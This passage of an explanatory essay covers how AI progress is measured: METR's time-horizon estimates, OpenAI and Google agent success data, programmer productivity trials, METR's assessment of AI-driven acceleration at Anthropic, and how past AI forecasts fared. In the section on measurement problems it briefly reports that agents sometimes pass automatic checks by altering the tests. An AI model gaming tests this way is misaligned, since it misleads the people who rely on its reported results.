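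The difference can be even larger for a single model. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is useful to someone who can easily check the work and discard failures, while the 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who has to rely on the result.

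Retrying a failed task helps only sometimes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A fast trend with wide margins

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of those estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee (2026) quotes from METR's website in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so the January figures are slightly out of date.

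| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

An increase from minutes to hours is too large to be measurement error. The speed of the increase is less certain. Horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days counting from 2023 and every 89 days counting from 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year and the last by about 17. The results also depend on which tasks are used. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, and GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes instead of 3 hours 34 minutes.

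The estimates become less reliable as models run out of tasks they cannot do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the other 26 take. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the figure for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

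Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many good programmers would take a month away from their jobs to do it.

Cheating is another problem. An agent may pass an automatic check without doing the task, for instance by changing the test its program has to pass. METR searches the records for such runs, and people review the suspicious ones. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. An estimate that varies this much reflects the scoring rule more than the length of task anyone could give the model.

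### Tidier than a job

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argued in January 2026 that METR's graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, so none depends much on taste or judgement. The agent works alone, and its surroundings change little unless it acts. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole task. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such points, and no model in the original study completed more than 30% of the messier half.

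Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is out of date, but the difference between tidy and messy tasks may have persisted. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. There is a similar gap on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the people who maintain that software rejected about half of the repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

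Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that supplied most of METR's original collection. Eleven of these consisted of tasks with published solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. His worry is reasonable, but these counts do not show how much the models had memorised.

His objections to the human times are weaker. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. Witkin says that paying them by the hour rewarded them for being slow, but METR also paid bonuses for speed. Suppose a programmer earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. She would get a $160 bonus for finishing it successfully and another $320 for finishing it fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn her $80 but could lose her the $320 bonus.

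If all the human times were three times too long, correcting them would shrink every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that grew with the length of the task would distort the trend. Such an error is possible, because METR relied most on estimates for the long tasks.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected human time as a measure of difficulty. One task, writing a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, takes people almost 24 hours. Its instructions alone are 3,000 words long, which a model can read in seconds. Circling each "r" in "strawberry" takes a person a moment, yet models of the time could get it wrong. Human time is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail, though it is still a natural unit for measuring how much human work a model could replace.

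METR acknowledges the main limit of its figures. It says its two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours, not what someone who knows the project could do in that time. It also expects time horizons to vary by factors of hundreds or thousands across different kinds of work.

### Work that needs judgement

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks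 that require judgement than at coding.

In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Training helps explain the difference, because reinforcement learning relies on attempts that a program can check. A program can't check a choice of research direction, since the answer may take a year to arrive and experts may still dispute it. A model can therefore help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be poor at designing a test.

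METR also tried a measure with no pass mark, the *expenditure horizon*, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR applied this measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed.

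Six models started from the volunteers' highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 to spend per attempt. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many were not very original. The project is real but unusual, because timing is enough to show whether an idea has worked. Agents would probably do worse on work without such a clear test. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra, so the expenditure horizons may already be too low.

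### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them, and Google DeepMind released similar data with Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do at work.

He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR had not tested the same models, so he estimated how they would do on its test from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A rise of about five points on the index had accompanied a doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. He estimated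 lengths of about six hours for the models at Google and nine hours for those at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the lengths he had calculated at the two companies.

Part of that gap comes from whose hours are counted. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the company data count the hours of people who know the project, this could account for a tenfold difference, leaving a factor of three or four unexplained. The larger number in the comparison is also a projection, because the index predicts METR's horizons beyond the range where METR trusts its own measurements.

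An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. For example, the model with a two-hour horizon reaches 80% at 24 minutes. If 15% of requests failed whatever their length, because they were ambiguous or a tool was broken, the model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it could do that only on tasks of about five minutes. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he says that the uncertainty does not change his conclusions. It is also debatable whether a model should be excused for all such failures, since a good colleague would ask what an ambiguous request means.

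Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing, matters more, because agents would make up a factor of 33 in about 20 months if real horizons doubled every four months. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October. Google published figures for only one period, so the evidence of a widening gap comes from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI's own update, *Research acceleration*, gives a more mixed picture. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

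If we fit METR's kind of curve through each pair of figures, using the middle of each range, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about two and a quarter hours, doubling roughly every five months. That is not far from the pace on METR's test. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, and the 80% values lie well below the task lengths that OpenAI's figures cover, but it fits Naam's finding that agents were getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

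Which of these trends matters depends on how the agents are used. A researcher who starts ten agents overnight and keeps the two good results benefits from the rising 50% horizon, but she benefits less if she has to spend the next morning finding out which two are good. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

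The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work, so a single horizon for "real work" would be as misleading as one from a benchmark. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Between August and October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks, and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure.

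Company data also calls for caution because employees choose which tasks to give an agent, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. If employees give a better agent harder or vaguer requests, its success rate may stay level while its ability rises. OpenAI's figures measure how well agents do the work they are given, which may have changed between March and October.

### What happens when people use the tools

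People using an AI tool have to write the request, wait, and check the answer, so the tool's success rate on a test does not show whether they get more done. The cleanest way to find out is to choose at random which tasks they can use the tool for.

In 2025, METR measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

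Because the tasks done with AI were chosen at random, the slowdown was not due to programmers saving the tool for harder jobs. But the trial covered few people, all of them working on code they knew very well, where a model's lack of background knowledge matters most. They also used models from early 2025, whose horizons were around an hour. The trial is therefore not evidence that agents slow programmers down in late 2026. Its more lasting result is that participants misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how much time AI saves them.

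Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve. Programmers who depend on agents may refuse to take part if they have to work without them half the time, or may withhold the tasks they most want help with. Either choice removes the cases in which AI saves the most time, so the trial would underestimate its effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another approach, which is to estimate time savings by automatically analyzing transcripts from coding agents. Transcripts record real work without requiring anyone to give up a tool, but they cannot show how long the person would have taken alone, or whether they would have done the task at all.

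Faster coding also doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had led to far more coding but only modestly more releases. Amdahl's law would predict something like this. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to release a program, making it five times as fast allows only about 1.5 times as many releases, and fewer if the team has to review all the extra code. Release counts are also an imperfect measure of output, because one release may contain a small correction and another a year's work.

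The effect is even harder to find in company accounts. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their profits was flat. This is poor evidence about what models can do, since a firm may use an excellent tool badly or pass the savings on to customers. The effect could also have grown at firms that already reported one, without changing the share. The survey result is better evidence about how long a new ability takes to change the way organisations work, which is the question Narayanan and Kapoor raised.

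## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has it, so if AI speeds up AI research, the effect should appear at those companies first. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase was due to AI.

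### What METR measured

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work, and they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, and counts of code written by people and by models. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. Because one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

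The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index uses results from many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This puts old and new models on one scale, even if the old models would score zero on the new benchmarks and the new models would get everything right on the old ones.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew the chart puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. Naam estimates that a five-point rise on Epoch's index accompanied a doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. If Anthropic's points are worth about the same, which nobody has established, that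 length used to double every four months and now doubles every two.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as writing that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3. This range is an opinion about how fast the models are really improving, although thezvi labels it a confidence interval. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the growth of the index. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the central figure, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

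### How firm the doubling is

The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

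The first explanation would weaken the finding, because a slow start makes later progress look faster. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 20 points a year rather than 15, the same 29 points would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times. METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

An index built from benchmarks also covers only work that people can specify and check. METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason. Models remain weaker where the work needs judgement, so the doubling may not extend to choosing what to research. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. Saturated tests can't measure further improvement, so recent progress could look slower than it was.

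Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

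This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it leaves the public depending on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges. The evidence METR could not publish also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. So the doubling is uncertain even for someone who trusts METR completely.

Brinsa gives an example of what outside access can add. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had substantially sped up its work, but put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models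 posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not 80% of the progress itself. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, without AI the company would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

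METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that growth in the computing power used to train models had not sped up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic withheld most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so it is the hardest number in the assessment for others to evaluate.

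A new method can change the pace of progress without AI systems helping with the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and that reasoning models, which are trained with a method people invented, seemed to be the cause. These models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before reasoning models were common, and ends in October 2025, when they were standard, so it mixes an older and a newer kind of progress.

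 Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that training is not the only use of computing power. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and some of the extra progress would then come from the chips. He uses a model in which:

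pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

AI would have to make the researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace through labour alone. If the company also doubles its computing power, doubling labour is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

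Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made the chips more useful, then AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too. The distinction still matters in practice, because if the speed-up needs a growing supply of chips for experiments, a shortage or a law limiting their use in experiments would slow it. Tadepalli thinks his result supports such a law.

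The amount of code is another, rougher measure of AI's effect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a personal analysis, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with him. The assumption matters a great deal because agents can write long-winded code that adds little.

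### How a twelvefold gain can double the pace

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable unreleased model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, METR thinks the company's progress has only doubled.

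The two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, if staff do 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is:

1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

The 55% is an illustrative figure, chosen because it gives the right total. Nobody has measured the share of Anthropic's work that AI speeds up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, connects the figures differently. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Software progress depends on both labour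 and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments follows its old trend, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the pace of software progress, because the square root of nine is three.

Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of about four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and leaves harder ones. Her new estimate is close to what the staff reported.

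Both calculations turn a gain of 10 or 12 into a doubling, but they differ on how much further gains would help. In the Amdahl example, 45% of the work never gets faster. If a better model made the rest 24 times as fast, the overall speedup would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1, and it could never exceed 2.2. On Cotra's assumptions, going from 12 to 24 would raise the overall speedup from about 2.2 to 2.9, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Future progress therefore depends more on whether thinking can substitute for experiments than on whether the staff's estimate of 12 is right.

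People may well be wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

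OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI reported that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A ten-person team that would rather lose four people than its agents must think that six people with agents do at least as much as ten without. If output is proportional to the number of people, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Researchers who believed that agents made them 12 times as productive should be willing to give up as much as eleven twelfths of the team. The companies use different models, and people may not want to trade away their colleagues even in theory, but the two sets of answers are so far apart that neither is a reliable measure of AI's effect.

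### What AI does and what people still do

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's own automation index gives similar results. In September the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings, so the index depends partly on their judgement of their own work. Leading 26% of the work can't by itself explain a doubling of the pace. Even if that work took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up, if it is real, must therefore come from Claude helping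 people with the rest.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. The word "intern" seems fair, because a person still had to step in for more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

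But OpenAI's researchers are using agents far more. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, more than double the month before. This shows that OpenAI considers the agents worth a lot of computing power, but spending is an input to research and could double without speeding up any discovery.

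*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) describes an outside test of whether agents could do a whole project. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since. But the experiment fits METR's account of Anthropic, where people still direct the research and AI carries out more and more of it.

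That division of labour also limits what we can infer from the doubling about understanding. A model that writes and runs experiments quickly can save a researcher weeks even if it often fails to detect meaningless results, as long as she catches them.

### A jump, a faster pace or an explosion

Anthropic's progress since October 2025 could be the start of several different patterns. Each pattern in the table begins with the rates that dprkay's figure implies, 15 points in the first year and 29 in the second. The numbers for later years are invented to show how the patterns differ.

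| Points gained in the year to October | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 15 | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| One-off speed-up | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Continuing acceleration | 15 | 29 | 43 | 57 |
| Explosion | 15 | 29 | 87 | 348 |

A jump might occur if Anthropic released an unusually large model and then returned to its old pace. Thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the trend. METR's data also include three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. With the newest of these, the estimated speed-up rose to 1.9, from 1.7 in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

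Dprkay thinks METR's chart rules out a jump without faster growth afterwards, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. If that is what happened, AI may have sped up Anthropic's research by less than the headline figure suggests. Dprkay also expects a better model to affect research only after a delay, because the next model has to be planned and trained first. If so, Mythos is unlikely to have caused much of the progress that immediately followed it.

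The public evidence thus supports a one-off speed-up of uncertain size, but the evidence that the acceleration is continuing is much weaker. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR's estimate is higher still. But all three figures lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the rise could come from adding a few data points to an uncertain trend.

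Cotra gives a reason to expect more than a single speed-up. Ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace of progress. If it increases faster than that, progress will speed up further. She calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year, but a year of data can't establish that the trend will continue.

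METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Some press accounts shortened this to "no bottlenecks". METR added that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and that it was not confident in its current view. It warned of a significant risk of faster acceleration but did not forecast it. The sceptics' argument about scarce computing power for experiments is still unresolved, especially if Tadepalli is right that such computing power has already contributed much of the gain.

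None of the public data show an explosion in AI progress. In September, Chan and colleagues also concluded that an explosion had not begun, and Cunningham and colleagues described the feedback loops as "not currently strong enough". In Davidson's growth model, whether progress explodes depends on *r*, the return on research effort once AI does all the research. METR's 1.9 is not an estimate of *r*, because people still do an essential part of the research at Anthropic.

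Anthropic's policy sets a lower threshold than an explosion. As Cotra describes it, the company must act when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether it has depends on the baseline as well as the current pace, since twice an unusually slow rate might fall short of twice the fastest one.

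Better public data would help distinguish between the possibilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic has not released figures on its agents' everyday work as detailed as OpenAI's. Such figures could show whether people are becoming less necessary or are just getting more help. Future index results will also help. If Anthropic's models gain about 29 points again by October 2027, the speed-up will look like a lasting change of pace, but a gain of 50 or 60 would be strong evidence that it is self-reinforcing.

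## How have the predictions on both sides fared?

We won't know for another year or so whether Anthropic's speed-up lasts. But both sides have made predictions about AI for years, and enough of the deadlines have passed to judge them. We can score only forecasts that name an event and a date, which excludes most of the singularity statements of 2026.

### Predictions of fast progress

In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus, who quotes this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet against it, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't take the bet, and 2025 ended without such a system. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post, grades a similar forecast by Musk "mostly false", but cautions that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge.

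Musk made a narrower forecast on 31 August 2026. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) reports that he now expects AI to do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". The deadline in his 2024 forecast was 20 months away, and the new one is 16 months away.

Daniel Kokotajlo did much better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right but lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

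Scott Alexander, who gave that verdict, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. But Williams, who is sceptical of a fast takeoff, also thinks the 2021 scenario held up surprisingly well. This is only one scenario, though, and people tend to remember the ones that came close.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numbers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025 and later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their median dates, by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

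In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best model scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

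By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rise may be partly because the group had stopped grading its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The group said its biggest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. It had also expected China to merge its AI projects by then, but saw no sign that it had.

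How well *AI 2027* has fared also depends on the measure. At its pace, models would complete tasks that take people about three working weeks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Naam estimated a task length of about nine hours for OpenAI's models on METR's test. If that length doubles every four months, those models are about 15 months behind the scenario. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

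### Predictions of failure

In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022), Marcus argued that making neural networks larger might already be bringing diminishing returns, and that AI would need to combine them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He gave no deadline, but his warning about a wall looks wrong, because GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessors. His second claim has held up better, since some of the strongest results of 2026 came from networks using symbolic tools, such as Lean in the Riemann proof and the programs that Astra wrote to play games. Marcus can fairly call these hybrids, though his article gave readers little reason to expect that the networks would write the symbolic part themselves.

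In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT could describe and predict but not explain. One of their examples was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means there is no point in talking to John. They thought a program might take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people. Current chatbots explain the sentence correctly.

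Chomsky and his co-authors also claimed that language models learn impossible languages, which no child could learn, as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it, such as one with the words shuffled. The models learned ordinary English more easily. Chomsky and his co-authors could answer that none of this is real understanding, but no event could prove that claim right or wrong.

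The clearest failed prediction on the doubters' side came from forecasters who weren't known as doubters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 people estimated how likely various events were. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

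An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so one such miss proves little. But superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that models reached on three other benchmarks. On average, they gave the four results a probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. All four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so the mistakes weren't independent.

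The superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters of both kinds were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks, so a forecaster's good record of predicting benchmark results is little help in deciding whether to trust their views on superintelligence.

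### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Doubters have mostly been wrong about particular tests, while the worst misses on the other side concerned AI that surpasses people at everything. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet that falls between the two. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

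- Follow a new film and describe it accurately
- Do the same for a new novel
- Write engaging obituaries without inventing facts
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
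- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

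If *p* is the probability that Brundage wins, the bet favours him only when:

2,000 × *p* > 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

That requires *p* to be above about 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

In July 2026, Marcus counted "no more than two" of the tasks as done. Nobody seems to have published a full score since, although GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof came later. Astra's success at games without instructions is relevant to the video game task, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

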